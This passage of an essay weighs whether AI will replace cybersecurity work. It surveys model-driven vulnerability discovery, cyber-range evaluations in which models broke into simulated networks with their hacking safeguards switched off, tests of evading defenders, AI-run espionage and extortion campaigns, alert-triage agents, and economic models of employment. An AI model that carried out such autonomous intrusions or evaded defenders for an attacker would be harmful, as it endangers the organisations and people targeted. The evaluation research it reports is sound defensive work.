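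These cases weaken the third premise. Attackers can usually find another route, but it may be so much worse that most of them give up. The argument therefore supports some lasting need for defence, but that need could be much smaller than today's.

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, added an economic argument in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). In one example, a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours, 10,000 times as many as the attacker, finds about 10,000 bugs, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 1%.

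AI could reverse that result. Suppose it gives both sides a thousand times as many hours. The attacker finds about 1,000 bugs in a year, but the defender finds more than 99.99% of all bugs, and the expected number known only to the attacker falls to about 0.05. The defender wins because almost no bugs are left to find, which is what Mozilla hopes to achieve with Firefox. Like the earlier model of a leaking bath, this one assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find. It also assumes that everyone installs the fixes.

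Anderson's other point is about incentives, and AI does less to change it. Security fails when the people who could provide it don't bear the losses from its absence. For many years, British bank customers who disputed a cash-machine withdrawal had to prove that the bank was wrong, while in the United States the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong. American banks therefore had more reason to prevent fraud, and Anderson reports that they spent less on security than British banks and got better results. The maker of a twelve-year-old router also has little reason to prevent attacks, because it has already been paid and an owner whose router helps to attack strangers may never notice. AI could make patches cheaper, but that doesn't help if nobody has a reason to write or install them.

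### Could machines do the defending?

Even if attackers never give up, the work of stopping them may be automated. Spammers have changed their wording for decades to get past filters, and the filters adapt by learning from the messages that users report. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software. Filters are still needed because spam remains a very large share of all email, but almost no company employs anyone to sort it.

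Spam is an easy case because a filter sees billions of examples and does little harm when it wrongly lets a message through. Convincing requests to an accountant to change a supplier's bank details are rarer, and missing one does more harm. Repairs to important software also carry risks. The PHP Foundation says that AI helps its team sort reports but "a person makes every call", though that describes how a careful team works with the tools of 2026. Cisco lists systems that already find and patch flaws automatically, including Google's CodeMender and those of seven finalists in a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency.

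Attackers are automating too. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, AI carried out 80–90% of the operation, and people stepped in at four to six points. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig described an extortion attack that a language model ran from beginning to end, after getting in through an unpatched service.

Cheaper attacks make more targets profitable. In the earlier example, deceiving an employee cost $8,000 and worked one time in five, so attacking a small business whose data was worth $20,000 lost money on average. If automation cuts the cost to $1,000, the same attack makes an average profit of $3,000. Small businesses would then need much more protection than they do now. Most have never employed security staff and could not afford to, so they would probably buy an automated service.

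## Which security tasks can AI now do without a person?

AI can already find software flaws and break into test networks without help, and it sorts alerts well under some conditions. There is much less evidence that it can respond to a real break-in or satisfy an auditor.

### Finding vulnerabilities

In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, published on March 30, 2026, Ptacek forecasts that agents will take over most vulnerability research. The argument starts from the shortage of experts. Good engineering kept many attackers out, but so did the scarcity of people who could find serious flaws. Those people mostly studied browsers, where a working attack brought the most money and prestige, and few bothered with a hospital's printers or a regional bank's routers. Companies came to depend on this neglect when they decided which risks to accept.

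Ptacek then argues that language models are unusually well suited to finding vulnerabilities. They have learned from vast amounts of source code and from published descriptions of every well-known kind of flaw. Finding a vulnerability mostly means recognising one of those kinds in a new place and searching through many possibilities to work out whether an attacker's data can reach it. An agent can check each guess by trying the attack, so it can continue for as long as someone pays for the computing. Willison summed up the combination as "baked-in knowledge, pattern matching ability and brute force".

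The main evidence came from Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic whose team used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 confirmed high-severity flaws. Carlini used no special security tools. A short script sent the model the same request for each file in a program, and further runs of the model checked the reports. Ptacek puts the success rate of this process at almost 100%. The same process also found a serious flaw in Ghost, a popular publishing system for websites, so it works on more than memory errors.

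If the forecast is right, attackers can try every target instead of choosing among them. Keeping source code secret would not help much, because agents can also analyse finished programs without it.

Ptacek discussed the forecast with veteran researchers. None disagreed with its direction, though some expected a less complete change. One, who works for a large software company, thought working attacks would remain difficult even if flaws became easy to find, because of layered defences, meaning several barriers that an attacker has to get through in turn. This researcher also expected experts in specialised analysis tools to keep an advantage. Another agreed that agents would find working zero-days in everything, but only as variations on documented themes. Specialists have never written down many of their techniques, so models may not have learned them.

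Ptacek accepts that this may leave room for people at the very top of the field. But most of the work is not new science, and in Ptacek's own career the most damaging finds tended to be the boring ones. Ptacek expects an agent to treat each barrier in a layered defence as another problem of the same kind.

The security writer Jericho replied in *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition* that layered defences matter mainly for difficult targets such as browsers. They don't protect a company whose public website has a flaw that exposes its customer database, and most break-ins need nothing more sophisticated than that. This makes Ptacek's forecast more plausible for ordinary flaws. Jericho was more sceptical about timing, partly because ChatGPT had invented every flaw it reported in an experiment a couple of years earlier, some of them in files that did not exist.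 That experiment is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Jericho also counted 265 vulnerabilities disclosed in 69 days in a single AI product, OpenClaw, so AI software is also adding to the number of flaws.

The Reformed Analyst, a newsletter whose author writes material for security vendors, objects that finding flaws was never the difficult part. Security teams already have more findings than they can handle. If AI replaces their false alarms with real flaws, they will still have a backlog, and people will have to decide which flaws matter and make sure the fixes hold. This is compatible with Ptacek's forecast, which is about finding flaws. Different people would often do the remaining work, since someone hired to find flaws in browsers is not necessarily good at managing a hospital's security fixes.

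In *AI and the Artisan Vulnerability Researcher*, the security company Root Evidence expects human research to become rarer and more specialised as the easy flaws disappear. It guesses that clearing the existing backlog will take at least a decade, and it doubts that AI will reliably invent new kinds of attack before people do. The company offers this as a defence of the profession, but a field with room only for the most gifted researchers would still have lost most of its jobs.

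Later tests support Ptacek on ordinary flaws, but the objection about layered defences may still partly hold. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security testing company that worked with OpenAI, set models 226 challenges on real software and hardware. The testers planted no flaws, and each challenge had a goal they could check. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released in July. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "elite" group.

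GPT-6 Astra also found zero-days in a widely used database and a common browser, though the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox. Irregular concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

### Breaking into a whole network

Attacking a company takes more than finding one flaw. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how well they do the rest of the work on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. Mythos finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

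AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no weak route for models to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models got through in every run they completed. The figures for time and cost come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

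| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. All twelve attempts succeeded, but this leaves some doubt about reliability, because a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all twelve about 5% of the time.

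The models also formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. This weakens the objection that models can only repeat what specialists have written down. OpenAI gives its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", to a model that can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. But an attack can combine steps in a new way without exploiting a new kind of flaw, so the objection may still hold for the most original research.

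AISI's test conditions differed from those of a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. The network had automatic defences but no security team to respond to the intruder. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud systems, so there were fewer ways in but also less to get through.

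The absence of a security team is the limitation that matters most for defenders' jobs. Hiding from defenders was the skill that improved least in Irregular's tests. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52% of the small evasion tasks, compared with 51% for its predecessor, while the success rate on finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. A competent security team might therefore have caught some of the twelve successful attacks. AISI plans to test entry from outside and movement within the network separately, which should show how much the extra access helped.

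### Testing a client's defences

Penetration testers work on networks that people are using. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ten professionals and several AI agents the same target, a university computer science network with about 8,000 machines. They compared ten hours of work from each person with up to ten hours from each agent, and scored findings by how serious they were and how much skill they required. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, ran in two versions, one using GPT-5 and the other a mixture of models.

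| | Rank among the 15 that found anything | Valid findings | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 of 13 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 9 of 11 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 6 of 11 | $18 |

The paper's best-known comparison, $18 an hour for ARTEMIS against $60 for a human tester, applies to the cheaper version of ARTEMIS, which beat five of the ten professionals. The version that beat nine of them cost about as much as a tester's salary. Both sides of the comparison understate the full cost. The $60 comes from an average US salary, and consultancies charge more than that. The cost of ARTEMIS includes the model fees but not the pay of the people who supervised it.

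One researcher watched the agents throughout and could stop them, while one of the university's IT staff monitored the network. The IT staff also let through some suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked. The professionals had less time than usual, since most penetration tests last one or two weeks.

ARTEMIS could follow several leads at once, whereas one of the professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms. It once reported logging in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed because it could not use a graphical interface well. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not open its page. When the researchers gave it hints about four of the flaws it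 had missed, it found all four, so its main difficulty was noticing them. Newer models use graphical interfaces better and would probably miss fewer flaws.

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a later test in which AISI used several models to attack a copy of its own research platform. Over two weeks the models found several real problems, including a five-step route that an ordinary researcher could use to reach other people's data. One model found this route for less than £150. The engineers could follow it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, though a more advanced one flagged some of it as abnormal.

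Asking models to read the source code and list security problems was the easiest method for AISI to set up, but it took the most staff time. The models marked many problems as high or critical, and AISI's most experienced engineers then had to work out which ones mattered. Some were impossible to exploit, some were problems that other parts of the system already dealt with, and others were compromises the engineers had made on purpose. AISI got clearer results when it let the agent try to reach forbidden data. A successful attempt left little room for dispute, whereas a listed problem might have had a good reason that wasn't recorded in the code.

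### Sorting alerts

An analyst in a security operations centre (SOC) who wrongly closes an alert may never find out. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on that decision. Each agent received one alert at a time, searched the logs for more evidence, and then either closed the alert or passed it to a person. The test used 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded activity, 225 of which came from an attack. All the agents used the same model, GPT-4.1, organised in five common ways. The best setup missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

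The agents often took an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, though it may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. One agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. Asking an agent to review its own conclusion made the results worse. In one version, the review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79.

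Tsegai and colleagues then split the work among several agents. One proposes a verdict, another looks for objections after seeing the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides whether to close the alert, pass it to a person or ask for more evidence. Closing an alert requires a more complete investigation than before. This system missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to people. A much smaller open model did nearly as well in the same arrangement, so how the work was organised mattered more than model size.

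The system passed on about 230 alerts, of which roughly 12 were harmless, or 1.2% of all 1,022 harmless alerts. A large SOC may receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, almost all of them harmless. At 20,000 a day, the same error rate would give analysts about 235 false alarms to check. That is far fewer than they would otherwise face, but still enough work for a small team.

The test provides less evidence about the most dangerous stages of an attack. In 220 of the 225 attack alerts, the intruder was still scanning a website for weaknesses. Only two came from an intruder gaining more control over a machine, too few to show how often the system would miss that.

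Agents do better when someone else has collected the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98% of alerts correctly on one dataset, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96% correctly. Tsegai and colleagues point out that this benchmark gives the model a file of network traffic selected for each alert, so it does not have to decide where to look. The models were also newer than GPT-4.1, which probably explains some of the difference.

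In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security operations center staff say they worry less about false alarms and more about missed attacks as they delegate more to language models.

### Repairing flaws

AI systems became good at writing patches before they became good at finding flaws. In *BountyBench* (2025), Andy Zhang and colleagues tested agents on 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. When told what the flaws were, the best agents fixed 90% of them, but unaided they found no more than one in eight. In the final of DARPA's competition in August 2025, seven automatic systems together found 54 and patched 43 of the 63 flaws that the organisers planted in real programs, at an average cost of about $152 a task.

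A patch can stop the crash that revealed a flaw and still be wrong. In Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025), most AI-written patches that stopped the crash failed when testers compared the program's behaviour with that of a correctly repaired version. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but measured success still depends heavily on the quality of the test.

Some repairs also involve a choice that no test can settle. For the PHP flaw that caused the October 2026 emergency, an agent might have written every possible fix in an afternoon, but the team would still have had to choose which users to inconvenience. The Reformed Analyst predicts that security teams will refuse automatic patching until they have seen it work many times, because a bad patch can stop a system the business depends on.

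### Responding to break-ins and satisfying auditors

Models are improving at investigating break-ins, which is the first half of an incident responder's job. For *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), Microsoft researchers recorded the logs of eight simulated attacks and asked models questions that an investigator would need to answer. The best model scored 0.37 out of 1 in the original study, and Microsoft later reported 0.56 for GPT-5. Because the attacks were recorded, the models did not have to deal with an intruder reacting to the investigation or a business waiting for its systems to be restored.

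Stopping an intruder can hurt the business as much as the attack does. When the British retailer Co-op noticed intruders in 2025, it shut down parts of its systems. Shelves went empty, and the company later estimated the lost sales at £206 million. The attackers told the BBC that the shutdown had prevented them from locking Co-op's machines, which might have cost far more. Someone had to decide within hours, and with little information, whether to accept a certain loss to avoid an uncertain one, and then answer for the decision.

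Companies already let software make smaller decisions of this kind. Many security products will lock an account or cut a laptop off from the network without a person's approval, because a mistake interrupts one employee's work for an hour or so. Mistakes do much more damage when an automatic system can affect every machine at once. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

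Fewer tests have covered compliance work. The most relevant may be *AIReg-Bench* (2025), in which Bill Marino and colleagues asked models whether descriptions of invented AI systems complied with articles of the EU's AI Act. The best model's ratings agreed closely with those of legal experts. The test covers one part of a compliance officer's job, comparing a document with a rule.

The rest of the job depends on whether a company does what the document says. Suppose its policy is to close the accounts of departing staff within a day, and an auditor finds seven still open. An AI agent with access to the personnel system could find those accounts faster than the auditor. A person would still have to learn that three belong to contractors who are coming back next month, decide whether that is an acceptable exception, and get a manager to accept the risk in writing.

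### How firm is the line?

AI has made the most progress on tasks where someone can quickly check whether an attempt worked and can afford to try again. Suppose an agent finds a real flaw in 5% of its attempts. After 100 attempts, the chance that it has found at least one is

1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 99.4%.

If a program can test each reported flaw, the 95 or so failed attempts out of 100 use only computing time. Without such a test, a person has to find the five real flaws among 100 reports, which is close to what happened to AISI's engineers with the source code.

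Alert sorting shows that repeating a task does not help much without a way to test the results. Tsegai and colleagues tried five arrangements, one of which investigated each alert three times and took a majority vote. That arrangement used more than five times as much computing as a single quick investigation and missed 31 more attack alerts. Together, the five arrangements caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, but nobody could have known in advance which arrangement to believe about each alert.

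The harder tasks depend on knowing details about a particular organisation, such as why an engineer left a connection open or which contractors are coming back. They may also require authority to stop part of a business, and someone to take the blame if the decision is wrong. People can do these tasks partly because of their position, so greater intelligence alone would not necessarily let a model do them.

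Even so, the line between the two kinds of task is not very firm. Researchers cut missed attack alerts from 40.4% to 3.1% by changing how the agents worked together, without using a better model. AISI's engineers could list the weaknesses they had accepted on purpose, and an agent could read that list the next time. A company that lets software isolate a laptop today might also give it the authority to isolate a whole office once the software has a good record.

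Models are also improving quickly. AISI tracks the length of security tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. The first rate is a bit less than a threefold increase in a year, and the second is almost sixfold. Newer models then beat both projections. AISI expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did.

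AI can fail at tasks that have a clear test of success. GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's elite challenges, although they had checkable goals.

Researchers also measure the tasks that are easy to score. They can build a test network and count how often a model breaks in, but they would struggle to score a decision to close a retailer's ordering system, because nobody learns what would have happened if it had stayed open. The shortage of results for incident response and compliance is therefore weak evidence that AI does these jobs badly.

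## When a machine takes over part of a job, what decides whether the job survives?

Few people have jobs that consist only of tasks AI can now do. An analyst who spends half the week on alerts also phones employees and writes reports. Whether the analyst's job survives depends on the rest of that work, and on how much more security customers buy once it costs less.

### Lower prices and more customers

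*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production as a set of tasks that firms give either to people or to machines. When machines take over a task, the firm needs fewer people to produce the same amount (the displacement effect). The product also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it and the firm needs more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Technology can also create new tasks, such as securing AI agents.

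Suppose a firm runs a security operations centre (SOC) for 1,000 client companies. It employs 100 analysts, and their pay is its only cost. AI then takes over half the work for each client and costs nothing to run. The displacement effect alone would leave 50 analysts. But the cost of serving each client has also halved, and competitors force the firm to halve its price. The number of new clients this attracts depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%.

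| Elasticity (e) | Clients after the price cut | Analysts needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 | −29% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 | none |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 141 | +41% |

More generally, let s be the share of the labour per client that machines take over. Labour per client falls to (1 − s) of its old level, and so does the price. The number of clients rises to (1 − s)<sup>−e</sup> of its old level. Multiplying labour per client by the number of clients gives

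employment relative to before = (1 − s)<sup>1 − e</sup>.

*AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) applies the same rule to whole industries. Better technology adds jobs when the price elasticity of demand, e, is above 1 and removes them when it is below 1.

Gans reports in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Under the rule, a firm with 100 analysts would keep them all only if clients bought ten times as much security. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would need 32.

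With elastic demand, the formula has employment rising as automation approaches 100%. At e = 1.5, the firm needs 316 analysts when s is 0.9 and 1,000 when s is 0.99. At s = 1 the formula no longer applies, because serving a client takes no labour and employment is zero however many clients there are. An occupation could therefore grow for years while machines took over nearly all of its work, then disappear when they took over the rest.

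New tasks can make up some of the loss. If clients also paid the firm to protect their AI agents, and this work took 20 analysts, the firm would employ 91 people instead of 71 at an elasticity of 0.5. But new tasks don't always appear fast enough. Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to explain why US employment had grown more slowly in the three decades before their study. They found that displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks had appeared more slowly and productivity growth had slowed.

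### More demand at the same price

Clients may also want more security even if its price stays the same, because they have more systems to protect or because attackers have become more active. Let D be the demand factor, the amount clients would buy at the old price divided by what they bought before. Employment is then

D × (1 − s)<sup>1 − e</sup>.

Security Boulevard's *Futurum Group Report Sees Cybersecurity Spending Reaching $521.7B by 2031* (2026) gives a rough idea of how fast D might rise. Futurum, an analyst firm, expects spending on security to grow by 7.6% a year from 2025 to 2031, down from 14% to 18% in the past. A March 2026 survey of 302 security chiefs by the consultancy BCG found yearly increases of about 7% to 12%. If D grew by 7.6% a year and e were 0.5, demand would take this long to offset different amounts of automation:

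| Share of labour automated | Analysts left out of 100 | Rise in demand needed | Years at 7.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71 | 41% | 5 |
| 75% | 50 | 100% | 9 |
| 90% | 32 | 216% | 16 |
| 99% | 10 | 900% | 31 |

The speed of automation therefore matters as much as its extent. At these values, employment would stay level if AI took over about 14% of the remaining labour each year, because growth in demand would offset the loss. If AI took over half the work within a year, employment would take several years to recover.

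The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts 21% more analyst jobs by 2035. If that figure reflects the growth in demand at today's productivity, that growth would offset automation of only about a third of the work, assuming a price elasticity of demand (e) of 0.5.

Spending is an imperfect measure of D because it includes software as well as people. It also equals price times quantity, so if AI makes security cheaper, clients could buy much more of it without spending more.

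### Where the calculation goes wrong

The cost of AI can reverse the result. If AI does half the work at half the cost of the analysts it replaces, the firm's costs fall by a quarter instead of a half, so it can cut its price by only a quarter. At e = 1.5, employment then falls by 23% instead of rising by 41%. If AI costs a tenth as much as the analysts, employment rises by 23%. Expensive automation is worse for workers because it displaces them without making the product much cheaper.

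The saving may also never reach the customer. Many companies run their own SOC, which has no price, and a manager who needs half as many hours can halve the team. Other employers, such as German tax advisers, charge fees that largely follow a fixed schedule. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed these advisers and told a random selection of them how much of their staff's work computers could already do, which was more than most had assumed. Those who were told then expected higher revenue and profits, but they barely changed their wage plans and did not change their hiring plans.

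Brüll and colleagues think the employers expected each clerk to serve more clients. That is possible if clients are already waiting at the fixed price, and German tax firms had been short of clerks for years. A security firm with a waiting list could do the same, but one whose clients already had all the monitoring they wanted would cut staff.

People can also easily overestimate s. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which examines the automation of governance work, notes that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases cost more than average. Suppose a SOC receives 800 routine alerts a day that take two minutes each and 200 difficult ones that take 20 minutes each. AI that closes every routine alert handles 80% of the alerts but only 29% of the work. At e = 0.5, employment falls by about 15%, but someone who used 0.8 for s would predict a 55% fall.

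The elasticity can change too. Bessen estimates that it fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. People buy a product for its most valuable uses first. When cloth was expensive, families bought only the clothes they could not do without, and each price cut made more uses affordable, such as curtains. Once people had cloth for almost every use, further price cuts increased sales only slightly. Productivity in cotton textiles rose almost 30-fold in the 19th century while consumption rose 100-fold, so employment grew. In the following century, similar productivity gains reduced employment.

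In VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment*, Bessen expects industries with a lot of unmet demand to gain jobs from automation. Security seems to be one of them, since most small businesses have never employed security staff. But if those businesses buy a fully automated service, they create almost no work for analysts, however much they buy. Lower prices also do little to increase some existing demand. For example, a company that has to pass one audit a year won't order a second because audits are cheaper.

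Bessen could estimate the elasticity of demand for cloth because records of its price and quantity go back two centuries. Security work has no obvious unit to count, so any figure for its elasticity is a guess.

### Bottlenecks

The formula also assumes that the value of one task doesn't depend on how well someone does the others, which is untrue of many jobs. The economist Michael Kremer made this point in 1993 with a model named after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the quality of a firm's tasks together instead of adding them up, so one bad step ruins the product. An excellent investigation of a break-in is worth little if nobody then shuts the intruder out.

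In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

For example, an incident responder might spend two hours on each of four tasks. Assume the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, with two hours giving a quality of 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine does one task at quality 1, the responder can spend 2 hours 40 minutes on each of the other three, which raises their quality to 1.33 and output to 1.33<sup>3</sup>, or about 2.4. Output would still rise if the machine did its task less than half as well as the responder did, as long as its quality was above about 0.42.

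When machines do three tasks at quality 1, the responder spends the whole day on the last one and does it at quality 4, so output is 4. If a machine also did the last task at quality 1, output would fall back to 1. The responder therefore becomes worth far more to the employer, until a machine can do the last task at quality 4. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures of how much of a job AI can do overstate job losses when the tasks depend on each other.

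The example is optimistic for workers, because spending eight hours on a decision instead of two rarely makes it four times as good. Greater output per worker also protects jobs only if customers want to buy the extra output. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each learn to make ten calculators a day instead of one. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, the firm needs only one worker.

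Imas adds that employers have more reason to automate jobs with few tasks. Automating one of 20 tasks saves some of the worker's time, but automating the only remaining task saves the whole salary. An analyst who only sorts alerts therefore has a riskier job than the only security person at a small company, who also sets up accounts, trains staff and answers auditors. A reader of Imas's essay concluded that employers might have little reason to finish automating a broad job like this until other firms had automated nearly all of it, and that the job could then vanish almost at once.

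### How much of the gain gets through

Software development provides the best measurements of bottlenecks so far. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from the same week a year earlier, and checked that the method found no such effect for tools without AI. The tools ranged from those that suggest the next few words of code to agents that work alone. The effect of adopting all of them shrank at each stage between writing code and publishing a program:

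| Stage | Output relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work needed at later stages, such as reviewing changes. They estimate that AI's output can replace this work only to a small extent. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, was 0.25, where 0 means no substitution is possible.

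At that value, speeding up a single stage can raise final output only up to a limit. If a 1% increase in the code reaching reviewers initially raises their output by 0.5%, even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%, unless reviewers worked more or got better tools. If the initial increase were 0.9%, the limit would be 115%.

The number of new apps also rose in most of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps did not. The new apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. The researchers could not measure software quality directly or observe most of the software that companies write for their own use. Their estimates cover tools available up to early 2026, and better agents may need less review.

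Security has similar bottlenecks. PHP's developers took ten weeks to fix a reported flaw, and a typical organisation takes six weeks to install a patch. An AI system that finds ten times as many flaws won't make computers ten times as safe while people still choose between fixes and schedule updates. These bottlenecks protect the jobs of people who do the slow work, but not those of people whose only skill is finding flaws.

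Tasks that hold up production may not remain bottlenecks. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation*, a theoretical paper from 2026, investment goes to these tasks because improving them is worth the most. The paper finds that when no task can easily replace another, the economy becomes fully automated in the long run. This result requires that machines can keep improving at every task as data accumulate. Data on serious break-ins are scarce and companies rarely share them, so incident response could stay a bottleneck longer than alert sorting.

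The order of the tasks matters too. Demirer, Horton and colleagues find that AI tends to take over runs of neighbouring steps, and that employers use it less in jobs where the steps it can do are scattered. An AI agent can collect the logs, check where a login came from and look up the account's owner, and an analyst can review the result once. If the analyst has to phone someone after each of these steps, handing each step to the agent and taking it back may take longer than doing the work.

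### Whether the easy or the hard tasks disappear

Even if an occupation keeps some of its tasks, different people may do them. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that pay and employment depend on which tasks machines remove. If machines remove the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify for it and pay rises. If they remove the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls.

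Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They used the wording of each task's official description to estimate how much expertise the task required, since descriptions of specialised tasks tend to contain rare words that appear mainly in one field. They then compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared.

Computers took over much of the routine work of both bookkeepers and inventory clerks, with opposite results. Bookkeepers lost simple recording tasks and kept the problem-solving. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. Inventory clerks lost expert tasks, such as working out prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Thompson gives taxi drivers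 as another example in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. Satellite navigation meant they no longer needed detailed knowledge of local streets, so more people became drivers and pay fell.

The same pattern held across the 303 occupations. Separately, occupations that lost tasks shrank, however easy or difficult those tasks were. The evidence on pay is stronger than the explanation for employment. Autor and Thompson assume that demand for each occupation's work has an elasticity above 1, and they acknowledge that bookkeeping jobs may have declined because customers already had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

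The theory predicts different results for different security specialisms. An AI system that closes routine alerts removes the simple part of a SOC analyst's job. Fewer people would be able to do the difficult investigations that remain, so pay should rise. For vulnerability researchers, AI is instead taking over the search for flaws, a skill that took them years to learn. The remaining work includes starting the agents, passing on their reports and answering questions from the software's maker. More people could do this, so pay should fall, though the number of jobs could rise if demand were elastic enough.

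But the remaining work may still need the old expertise. AISI's engineers discovered that deciding which of 100 reported flaws matter can be as hard as finding them, and a tester who can't recognise a false report is not much help with this. If the agents become reliable enough to need no checking, vulnerability researchers' expertise will no longer protect their jobs.

Employers can also regroup tasks into different jobs. Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI reads the scans. The hospital could combine the radiologist's remaining work with supervising the AI, or give one person the discussions with doctors and another the supervision. A company could give the rest of a security analyst's job to its system administrators. Autor and Thompson assume that people in the occupation keep the remaining tasks, so their theory would not predict what happens to that analyst.

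### Jobs that the law requires

Some laws require a person to be responsible for security. New York's financial regulator requires most of the banks and insurers it supervises to appoint a chief information security officer, who reports to the board and signs a yearly compliance statement with the top executive. US health privacy rules require hospitals to name a security official. The European Union's NIS2 directive, which covers sectors such as energy and transport, requires managers to approve and oversee security measures and allows countries to hold them liable.

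These rules are hard to satisfy with a machine because they exist partly to give regulators someone to punish. In 2022 a US jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a government investigation and concealing a crime after a data breach. CSIAC's *Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* also lists regulatory compliance and accountability among the factors that affect how far AI can replace labour in security.

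But such laws protect very few jobs, because they require a person to answer for the work without requiring a team to do it. New York also lets a company appoint someone employed by an outside supplier. If 10,000 companies each need a responsible person, and each person serves one company, the law supports 10,000 jobs. If AI prepares the evidence and reports, so that one person can serve 20 companies, the law supports 500. Regulators could limit the number of clients per person, but lawmakers would have to decide that this was worth the cost.

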